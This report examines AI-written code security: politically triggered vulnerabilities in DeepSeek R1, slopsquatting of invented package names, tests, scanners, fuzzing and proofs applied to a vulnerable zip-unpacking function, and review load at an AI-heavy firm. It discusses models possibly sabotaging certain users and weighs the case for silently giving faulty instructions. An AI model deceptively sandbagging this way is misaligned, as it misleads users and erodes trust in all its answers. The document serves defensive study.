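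Without trigger words, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The share was 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. If the figure comes from a single version of the instruction, 68 of 250 answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. That is modest evidence, because a high number could have turned up by chance in any of 120 other versions. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Those results would be more convincing, but CrowdStrike gives neither the separate rates nor the statistical test.

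The judge is another weak point. One CrowdStrike employee scored 85 answers by hand, and the judge scored 91% of them correctly. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between prompts, but a judge whose scores are affected by political words could create one. CrowdStrike does not mention a check for this. The ETH researchers avoided the problem by testing the programs with attacks.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working application with a sign-up form, a password database and an administrator's page, but it never added code to check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The company says websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

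### Side effect or intent

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of other training, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then affect the code it writes. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others.

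Some press coverage leaned towards treating the flaws as deliberate. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* took the numbers as a sign of how far DeepSeek is "designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That description better fits CrowdStrike's finding that R1 refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its reasoning. The developer may well have trained R1 to refuse such requests, but this does not show that it trained R1 to write flawed code.

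The flaw rates cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, since a developer who wanted to sabotage certain users could in principle produce the same pattern. R1's written reasoning might help, but CrowdStrike quotes it only for the refusals, not for the flawed programs. Testing a version of the model from before its political training would be more informative.

Another possible explanation is that R1 writes worse code for any unusual client. This is hard to rule out because every place or group on CrowdStrike's list except the United States is politically charged, and the list includes no obscure but uncontroversial place for comparison. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but published only their baseline rates and not their results with trigger words.

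CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, which gives the result some support but is hardly an independent replication. R1 is now nearly two years old, and Wu and colleagues tested the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for political triggers. CrowdStrike, which sells security products and advertises them beside the study, advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. The ETH results, which don't involve political triggers, support that advice.

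### Whether a model should ever give worse instructions silently

Neither study shows a model weakening its work on purpose. But if a model suspects a user of planning harm, its developer might want it to give instructions that look right and fail.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models forbid deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the model's best. Askell and Carlsmith call this "deceptively sandbagging" in *Claude's Constitution*. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that this is a good rule for people too.

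OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is less strict. The October 2025 version tells models not to lie or covertly pursue goals unless someone with the authority to do so explicitly instructs them to (OpenAI, 2025). It also makes an exception for cases where even a refusal would reveal something dangerous or confidential. The model should then "answer as if it did not know the information". In the example given, a user describes a procedure to find out whether it leads to a chemical weapon. A refusal would confirm the guess, and someone who can ask repeatedly could piece together the whole answer from the pattern of refusals.

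OpenAI published a reorganised version of the Spec in October 2026. Under the new version, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with an earlier one and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". Models do not always follow such rules. In its own tests, OpenAI measured an overall compliance rate of 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

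The case for silence is that an open refusal helps an attacker, who learns to rephrase the request or try another model. A plausible answer that fails could waste weeks of the attacker's time. A lie seems a small harm compared with a weapon that kills many people.

But a model's suspicions will often be wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 100,000 people who ask about a sensitive subject mean harm, and that a model correctly suspects 9 of them but also suspects 1% of the others. If it gave faulty instructions to everyone it suspected, they would go to 9 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless people could respond to an open refusal by explaining themselves or asking someone else. But if they don't know the instructions are faulty, a student might spend a month on an experiment that cannot work, or a company might deploy a vulnerable program and expose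 customers who never used the model.

Faulty answers may not stop the dangerous few either, because a skilled person can test and repair them, while a refusal leaves nothing to repair. They also harm everyone else, because users who know that a model sometimes does this have reason to doubt all its answers. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point about dishonesty in general: Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

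OpenAI's example of the user who keeps probing is the best argument for some deception, but even in that case the model only has to pretend not to know. That is much safer than giving faulty instructions that could injure whoever follows them.

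## Imports of software packages that do not exist

An agent's program also depends on code that the agent did not write. To read tables from a PDF or connect to a database, programmers usually install a package, which is ready-made code that somebody else published. Most Python packages come from a public registry named PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one named npm. A single command with the package's name downloads it, and an import statement makes its code available to the program. Package names generally go to whoever claims them first. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews first uploads.

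A language model normally writes a package name without looking it up. According to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, it predicts a plausible name from patterns in its training data. Package names follow loose conventions, so a wrong guess can look normal. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces the invented name react-codeshift to two real tools for updating JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a model that made up package names when a colleague asked it to connect his program to an uncommon database, a task for which no obvious package existed.

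An invented package name does little harm at first, because the install command fails with an error. But a stranger can register the name and upload malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The same command then succeeds, so the mistake is harder to notice even though the program hasn't changed. The stranger's code can run during installation, often to steal passwords and access keys stored on the computer.

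### 576,000 programs from 16 models

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They collected 576,000 answers from 16 models, testing 14 in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only. About half the prompts were questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

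The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its program needed and which the original task needed, as a user might after an error message. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names.

The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, while the best open model had a rate of 13.63%. The overall figure mostly reflects open models that are now more than two years old, though people still cite it as a fact about AI in general, for example in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026).

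An attacker needs invented names that come up repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name returned in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. But 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a registry that blocks lookalike names would stop few of them.

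The researchers also tried to reduce these errors in two of the open models. Retraining a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages cut its rate of nonexistent packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard programming problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to each prompt only brought the rate down to 12.2%.

### Rates for models from 2026

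In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. He checked the package names against the live registries in November and counted a name as invented if it did not exist when the model wrote it.

| Model | Invented names (% of package mentions) | Answers with an invented name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
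| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst by one measure and best by the other mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The old figure for commercial models therefore still roughly holds, but the one for open models no longer fits the strongest of them, such as DeepSeek V3.2. Small open models remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 39.2% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, across four programming languages. Larger models in the same families had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower, but none reached zero. Spracklen and colleagues had measured only 13.63% for a DeepSeek model of about that size, which shows how much the result depends on the prompts and the method of counting.

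Churilov also used a different method, taking names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. A Python package's name can differ from the name a program imports. For example, programs import the PyYAML package with `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct imports of this kind as invented and reported rates of up to 6.10%. The new rates could still understate how often models invent packages in everyday use, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

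All five models invented the same 104 names. About half of these differ from a real package's name by a single character, so they are closer to real names than most of the invented names that Spracklen and colleagues collected. Anyone who registered one of these names could catch users of all five models, if the registry allowed it. Churilov had sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, who replied that their rules allowed 41 of the Python names to be registered. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open to registration.

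These rates come from models that could not look anything up. Churilov expects that an agent with a search tool might avoid invented names altogether. But TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and the editor Cursor with live checks of package names, reduced invented names but did not eliminate them.

### Demonstrations and attacks

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes the best-known case of an invented package name that drew real downloads, a demonstration by the researcher Lanyado. He uploaded an empty Python package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had recommended although the real tool belongs to a package with another name. He also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered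 authentic, and the instructions for a research project at Alibaba included installing it. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and notes that bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes could also explain the downloads.

The name react-codeshift spread through instructions written for AI agents. In October 2025, a developer published 47 AI-written "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a task, and at least two contained commands to run the nonexistent tool. By January 2026 the name was in 237 code repositories, nearly all of them copies of the first. Eriksen then registered a harmless package under that name. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day. He thinks the later downloads came from agents, because downloads of an unused package normally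 drop to zero. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from download counts alone.

People also write instructions that point to missing packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of a database tool and finding that nobody had published the package it named. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers, as a demonstration, registered a name that existing documentation pointed to, and that a Fortune 500 company's agent contacted their server within an hour.

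Attacks are harder to attribute, because a malicious package with a plausible name might be aimed at people who guess or misremember a package's name. Durnas cites unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened form of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. It still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. She thinks it may be slopsquatting but concedes that nobody can prove what the attackers intended.

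Koi Security, a company that investigates malicious packages, says the attackers in a campaign it named PhantomRaven registered package names that AI assistants invent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. The first wave involved at least 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Endor Labs' *Return of PhantomRaven* later identified another 88 packages, 81 of which were still on npm at the time. The attack was large, but these counts don't measure how many victims installed a package because a model had suggested it.

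Of 2,282 package names that Churilov's models had invented, strangers had claimed 25 (about 1%) roughly six months later. One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package, and a third was a declared reservation. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22. His list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. Strangers registered those names no more often than the rest, but the study could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

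### Registry lookup

The simplest defence is to check that a package exists before installing it. In October 2025, this check would have exposed react-codeshift as an invented name. After 14 January 2026, the name would have passed because Eriksen had published a package under it, and an attacker's package would have passed too. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, the check always misses it, even when repeated. Checking early is still worthwhile because it can keep an invented name out of instructions that other people will copy.

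A harmless package that does the wrong job can also pass a lookup. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, arranges text into tables and was last released in 2012. A user who wants to extract tables from a PDF needs tabula-py instead.

More elaborate checks examine the package as well as its name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system for models that run on a user's own computer. It matches import names to packages, classifies each package from its registry details, and prompts the model again if a name looks invented. Each retry raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. This may stop the model from repeating the same name, but Spracklen and colleagues found that higher temperatures also produce more invented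 names.

### Approved lists and lock files

A company can instead restrict its agents to packages that someone has already vetted. This blocks invented names, even those a stranger has registered, unless someone adds them to the list by mistake. It also blocks sound packages that nobody has vetted yet. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and reactive, and point out that they need constant updating. The basis for approval also matters, because a list of packages with many downloads might have included huggingface-cli.

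A lock file protects a project from later changes to its packages. It records the exact version of every package the project uses, usually with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. Later installations fetch the same versions and stop if the contents don't match the checksum. If an attacker takes over a sound package, projects with a lock file don't automatically receive the attacker's new version.

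The lock file does not protect a project the first time it installs an invented package, because the file records the malicious version and its checksum, and later installations reproduce them. A reviewer can still see the new package as a new entry in the lock file, and a strict installation fails if the program requires a package that the lock file lacks. Commands that download and run a tool once, like those in the react-codeshift instructions, normally bypass the project's lock file.

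### Age, ownership and isolation

Checking a package's history can help expose a fake. Churchill describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended a package under an invented name that an attacker had already registered. The firm requires a manual check of every package an AI suggests. The engineer found that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

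Some teams automate part of this by refusing any package or version younger than a set age. That gives others time to discover malware, but it also delays urgent security fixes, and it fails if the malware stays undiscovered, as with the 81 remaining PhantomRaven packages. An old package, such as tabula, can also be the wrong one. Durnas advises checking who published a package and when, and warns that malicious packages can have steady downloads. A trustworthy owner doesn't guarantee that a package is safe either. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a weakness in a system that lets projects publish new versions without a stored password.

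Installing packages in isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. The agent installs the package on a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords or customer data and can reach only the network addresses it needs. Malicious code may still run there, but there is little for it to steal.

The isolation has to continue after installation. Some teams only block the scripts that packages run while installing, but *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes nearly 800 malicious npm packages that don't need those scripts. Their code starts when a program imports them, so it can run during an ordinary functional test. If the team then moves the program to a live server, it moves the malicious package there too.

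## One unsafe function put through tests, scanners, fuzzing and proof

Vetting packages doesn't check the code that an agent writes itself. Programmers check that code mainly with ordinary tests, static analysis, fuzzing (running the program on many generated inputs) and formal verification (proving mathematically that the program follows a rule). The zip importer that can write files outside its own folder is a good case for comparing these methods, because AI models often get file paths wrong. When Wu and colleagues tested six agents, only 24.3% of attempts at tasks about paths and files produced code that both worked and was secure.

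### The function and its repair

Suppose a website lets users upload a zip archive, and this Python function unpacks it into a folder:

```python
import os, zipfile

def unpack(archive_path, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):      # a folder, not a file
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
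            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(name))
```

For each file, the function joins the folder's path to the name stored in the archive and writes the contents there. If the folder is `/srv/inbox` and the name is `photos/cat.jpg`, the file goes to `/srv/inbox/photos/cat.jpg`. But in a path, `..` means one level up. A file named `../settings.ini` goes to `/srv/inbox/../settings.ini`, which is the same place as `/srv/settings.ini`, and overwrites any settings file already there. A name that starts with a slash can also put the file outside the folder, because `os.path.join` then drops the folder's path.

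The repair works out where the file would really go and stops if that is outside the folder. These lines replace the one that sets `target`:

```python
            root = os.path.realpath(folder)
            target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
            if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
                raise ValueError("outside the folder: " + name)
```

`realpath` resolves every `..` and follows symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point somewhere else. `commonpath` finds the leading part that two paths share, which is the folder itself when the file is inside it. A simpler check that the target path starts with the folder's path would wrongly accept `/srv/inbox-old/notes.txt` as being inside `/srv/inbox`.

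### Ordinary tests

A programmer might test the function on an archive with a text file, a photo in a subfolder and an empty folder, then confirm that everything arrived intact. Both the flawed function and the repaired one would pass. The test runs every line of the flawed function, so a coverage report, which shows how much of the code the tests have run, would give 100%. An archive with a file named `../settings.ini` would expose the flaw, and the hidden security tests of Wu and colleagues work this way. But a programmer who thought of that test would probably have included the check in the function as well.

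AI-written patches (proposed code changes) often pass a real project's tests but are still wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The researchers read 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had wrong logic, and another 35 handled the main case but missed an edge case, as `unpack` does.

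Stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. For 53 of the 500 issues, the new tests at first required details specific to the official fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests. OpenAI has noticed the same problem in projects' own tests, which developers often write to check one specific change.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project, and these four did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

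That half includes patches the maintainers turned down for poor style, so it is not a rate of subtle flaws. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models could revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Still, METR found that the tests erred mostly by passing bad patches, not by rejecting good ones. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found a good patch for only one of them.

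### Static analysis

A scanner can find the flaw in `unpack` without a hostile archive. Its rules mark `archive.namelist()` as a source of untrusted text and `open(target, "wb")` as a dangerous place to use it. The scanner then traces the text from `name` through `os.path.join` to `target` and into `open`. If it recognises no check along the way, it issues a warning.

CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has a rule for this flaw in tar archives, a format similar to zip. GitHub's *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction* rates the rule's precision as medium and suggests rejecting any name that is an absolute path or contains two dots in a row. A scanner can easily recognise that fix, but the fix also rejects a harmless file named `notes..txt`. The rule is for Python's tar library, so `unpack` needs a different one.

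CodeQL may still raise an alarm after the repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects and read 500 false alarms from the ten rules that produced the most. In 36.6% of these, CodeQL had overlooked a check or other limit on the value. One example was code that resolves a path and compares it with an allowed folder, as the repaired `unpack` does. Most of the other alarms concerned text from a trusted source or code that attackers could not reach, such as test code.

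Across 73 projects, the rule for file paths alone raised 1,195 alarms that did not match a known vulnerability. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the ten rules to recognise the harmless patterns. The new rules removed 81.8% of the false alarms they had read, but only 15.8% of everything the rules reported, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. They also removed one of the eight correct findings.

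Scanners miss many flaws in AI-written code too. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 samples from the model GPT-4o by hand, each for one particular weakness, and compared their verdicts with those of two scanners. The reviewers found 39% of the samples vulnerable. (The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the study's other figures.)

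| Scanner | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66% | about 11% |
| Semgrep | 46% | about 31% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 70% | about 6% |

Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but it disagreed with them on about a third of the individual samples. The totals were close because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A study that reports only a scanner's overall rate can therefore look accurate even when many of the scanner's individual results are unreliable.

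How well a scanner does depends largely on whether it has a rule that fits the flaw. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers checked CodeQL's verdicts on 40 AI-written programs by hand and agreed with 37. But *Broken by Default* tested scanners on 90 programs with flaws that a mathematical solver had confirmed, mostly the unchecked size calculations described earlier, and CodeQL found none of the flaws. Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, together flagged two programs, and only because those programs also used a risky text function.

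A scanner may also fail to show whether a repair worked. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on real C and C++ code from before and after security fixes. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable versions and 47.9% of the fixed ones. Almost two thirds of the findings came from a single generic rule. The code was not AI-written, but nothing suggests that the rule would work better on AI-written code.

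### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on thousands or millions of generated inputs. It usually starts from valid inputs, changes them at random and keeps any that reach new parts of the code. By default it reports crashes, hangs and memory errors. When `unpack` reaches a file named `../settings.ini`, it writes the file and finishes normally, so the fuzzer reports nothing.

The programmer therefore has to state the rule that no file may leave the folder, in a form that a computer can check after every run. A simple version looks like this:

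```python
import os, tempfile

def check(archive_path):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as outer:
        folder = os.path.join(outer, "inbox")
        os.mkdir(folder)
        try:
            unpack(archive_path, folder)
        except ValueError:
            pass                # the function may refuse an archive
        assert os.listdir(outer) == ["inbox"]
```

The check places an inbox inside an empty outer folder and fails if the outer folder contains anything else after unpacking. It catches `../settings.ini` but not `../../settings.ini`, which lands above the outer folder. A thorough version would run the function on a disposable machine and compare the whole disk before and after.

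The fuzzer also works better if it generates valid archives and varies the names. Random changes to the raw bytes rarely get a new name as far as the write, because a zip file stores each name twice and Python won't read the file if the two copies differ. If the generator picks each character at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, ten digits, the dot and the slash, one name in 64³, or 262,144, begins with `../`. At a thousand archives a second, finding one takes about four minutes on average. The fuzzer can't work towards such a name step by step, because `unpack` has no separate code for names like it. A programmer who has already guessed the flaw can add `../` to the generator's list of fragments and find it almost at once.

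Fuzzing results depend heavily on this kind of preparation. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an AI model's work on zlib, a compression library that already had a public fuzzing set-up. That set-up fed random inputs to the library's file functions. The model's most successful set-up also imitated an operating system that accepts data more slowly than the library sends it, and found bugs that occur only in that situation.

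Crashes can also be false alarms. The model found a real crash in zlib, but it occurred only if the program calling the library behaved unrealistically. Trail of Bits, a security company, says weaker models tend to report such crashes as serious.

### Proving that no file leaves the folder

Fuzzing tries many archives, while a proof covers all of them. Somebody writes the rule as a formal specification, a person or an AI writes a proof that the program obeys it, and a separate program checks the proof. For `unpack`, let W(a, f) be the set of places where the function writes when it receives archive a and folder f. The specification is then:

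*For every archive a, folder f and place p: if p is in W(a, f), then p is inside f.*

The proof for the repaired function uses induction on the number of archive entries. At the start the function has written nothing, so the rule holds. If the rule holds after some number of entries, then at the next entry the function skips a folder, stops with an error, or writes to a target that has just passed the check. In each case, everything written so far is inside the folder, so the rule holds for an archive of any length. The same argument fails for the flawed function because nothing ensures that the target is inside the folder, and `../settings.ini` is a counterexample.

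The proof is about a model of the file system, which may differ from the real one. It assumes that `realpath` correctly reports where a file will land and that nothing changes between the check and the write. If another program replaced a subfolder with a symbolic link between those two steps, the file could land outside the folder even though the proof is valid. A cruder model might treat a path as a plain list of names and leave out links, which would make the proof easier but less useful.

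Python's developers made a comparable mistake, though no formal proof was involved. Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security project, lists a flaw from 2007 that let tar archives write files outside the destination folder. The developers later added a filter to block such archives. In June 2025, the Python Software Foundation warned that files could still be written outside the folder with the filter on, according to OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025). Alpha-Omega lists two more ways around the filter, both involving symbolic links. A proof that considered only the text of the paths would not have ruled those out.

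### Specifications that are proved and still useless

The programmer might instead ask for a proof that `unpack` writes every file in the archive. If every write succeeds, the flawed function meets this specification for all archives, including hostile ones. The repaired function fails it because it refuses to write `../settings.ini`. A team that relied on this specification would therefore certify the unsafe version and reject the safe one.

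| Specification | Flawed function | Repaired function | Function that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every file in the archive | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| Never writes outside the folder | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |
| Never writes outside the folder, and writes every file if all names stay inside it | Fails | Meets it | Fails |

Even the last specification allows an upload to overwrite files already in the folder, and it sets no limit on how much disk space a small archive can fill when it expands.

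Weak specifications are common in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were badly translated from another language. Some of the weak specifications had trivial solutions, which the models supplied. This was not cheating, because the models had proved what the specifications required.

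Specifications also commonly omit speed. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote programs for 100 medium-difficulty programming problems and proved 52 of the programs correct. Only 6 of those 52 passed the ordinary tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, because the specifications defined the right answer but did not limit running time.

A proof system can help expose a specification that is impossible to meet. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) let agents submit a formal proof that a specification in the benchmark contradicted itself or that the official solution broke it. This revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) similarly reports 588 proofs and nine refutations, each refutation showing that the stated goal was false. But this kind of check would not expose a problem with "writes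 every file in the archive", because that specification is neither false nor contradictory. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a specification is the right one, so people still reviewed every one.

### How often AI can write the proof

Models have improved quickly at proofs. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models, and at least one succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which is for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in many steps of a proof, while in Lean the writer has to supply more of them.

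Revising a proof after an error makes a large difference. *Eureka* (2026) compares published results on VERINA, a benchmark of short Lean programs. General-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of the tasks, even with 128 separate attempts at each. Four agent systems that revised their proofs in response to Lean's error messages all proved at least 84.7%. The systems used different models and budgets, so the feedback may not account for the whole gap.

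The same thing happened on VeriContest, a benchmark of about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust. In results reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each task and wrote correct code for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. When given both the code and the specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for 14%. It produced all three from a plain description for only 5%.

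By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had reported proofs for every problem. The researchers translated the code and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could run Lean any number of times, so the result isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. The researchers therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original proof task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49 within ten tries, although the published answers may have been in its training data.

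In all these proof tasks, the agents started from specifications that experts had reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company sells verification, say they don't yet know how well the method works on customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. GPT-5.5 failed at that step on about half the problems.

Whole projects were also harder than single functions. The best agent in *Vero*, running on GPT-5.5, wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 of 43 projects. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but a partial result gives little assurance if the rule about the folder is among those left unproved.

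Length alone is no longer much of an obstacle to formal proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computers checked every step, and the communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. People still had to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that it was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would also accept a proof of some other statement, but they could ignore most of the 17 million lines. They also had to trust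 the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof. Lean (2026), a presentation by the language's developers, lists several independently written checkers, which make it less likely that such a bug would go unnoticed. Proving a function like `unpack` correct also requires somebody to work out what rule it should follow, whereas mathematicians already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says.

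### A proved program under fuzzing

The Lean presentation also describes a version of zlib, usually called lean-zip, that an AI wrote in Lean. The AI proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, as long as the data fit within a size limit. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip passed zlib's tests too, and it has proofs about other parts of the compression method.

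*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes removing the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, a compression program, and having a Claude agent attack it. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105 million runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for a program of this kind, but they found one in the software that runs Lean programs. Every proof about a Lean program depends on the assumption that this software is correct.

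The other bug was in lean-zip's code for unpacking archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. The code read a file's size from the archive and tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size, so a tiny archive could crash the program. Like `unpack`, it relied on an unchecked value chosen by whoever made the archive. The fuzzers caught this bug because it caused a crash. The tools kirancodes lists detect crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a file silently written outside its folder.

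## Code review at a firm that doubled its output with AI

A colleague who reads `unpack` might notice the missing check that ordinary tests and a fuzzer on its default settings don't detect. On most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and someone else reviews it before merging it into the program. AI helps programmers write changes faster, but it doesn't give their colleagues more time to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where this became a problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

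### How the company reached its target

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the target itself. The method assumes that AI users' output would otherwise have kept pace with their coworkers'. It had done so before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

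The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then grew with further use. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it was due to AI. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

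### More approvals without comment

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Type of review | Before (% of pull requests) | After (% of pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89 | 68 |
| Review by a person with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Approval by a person without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |
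| Automated review by AI | about 19 | about 84 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may read carefully and then approve without commenting, so the figures don't show exactly how much reading declined.

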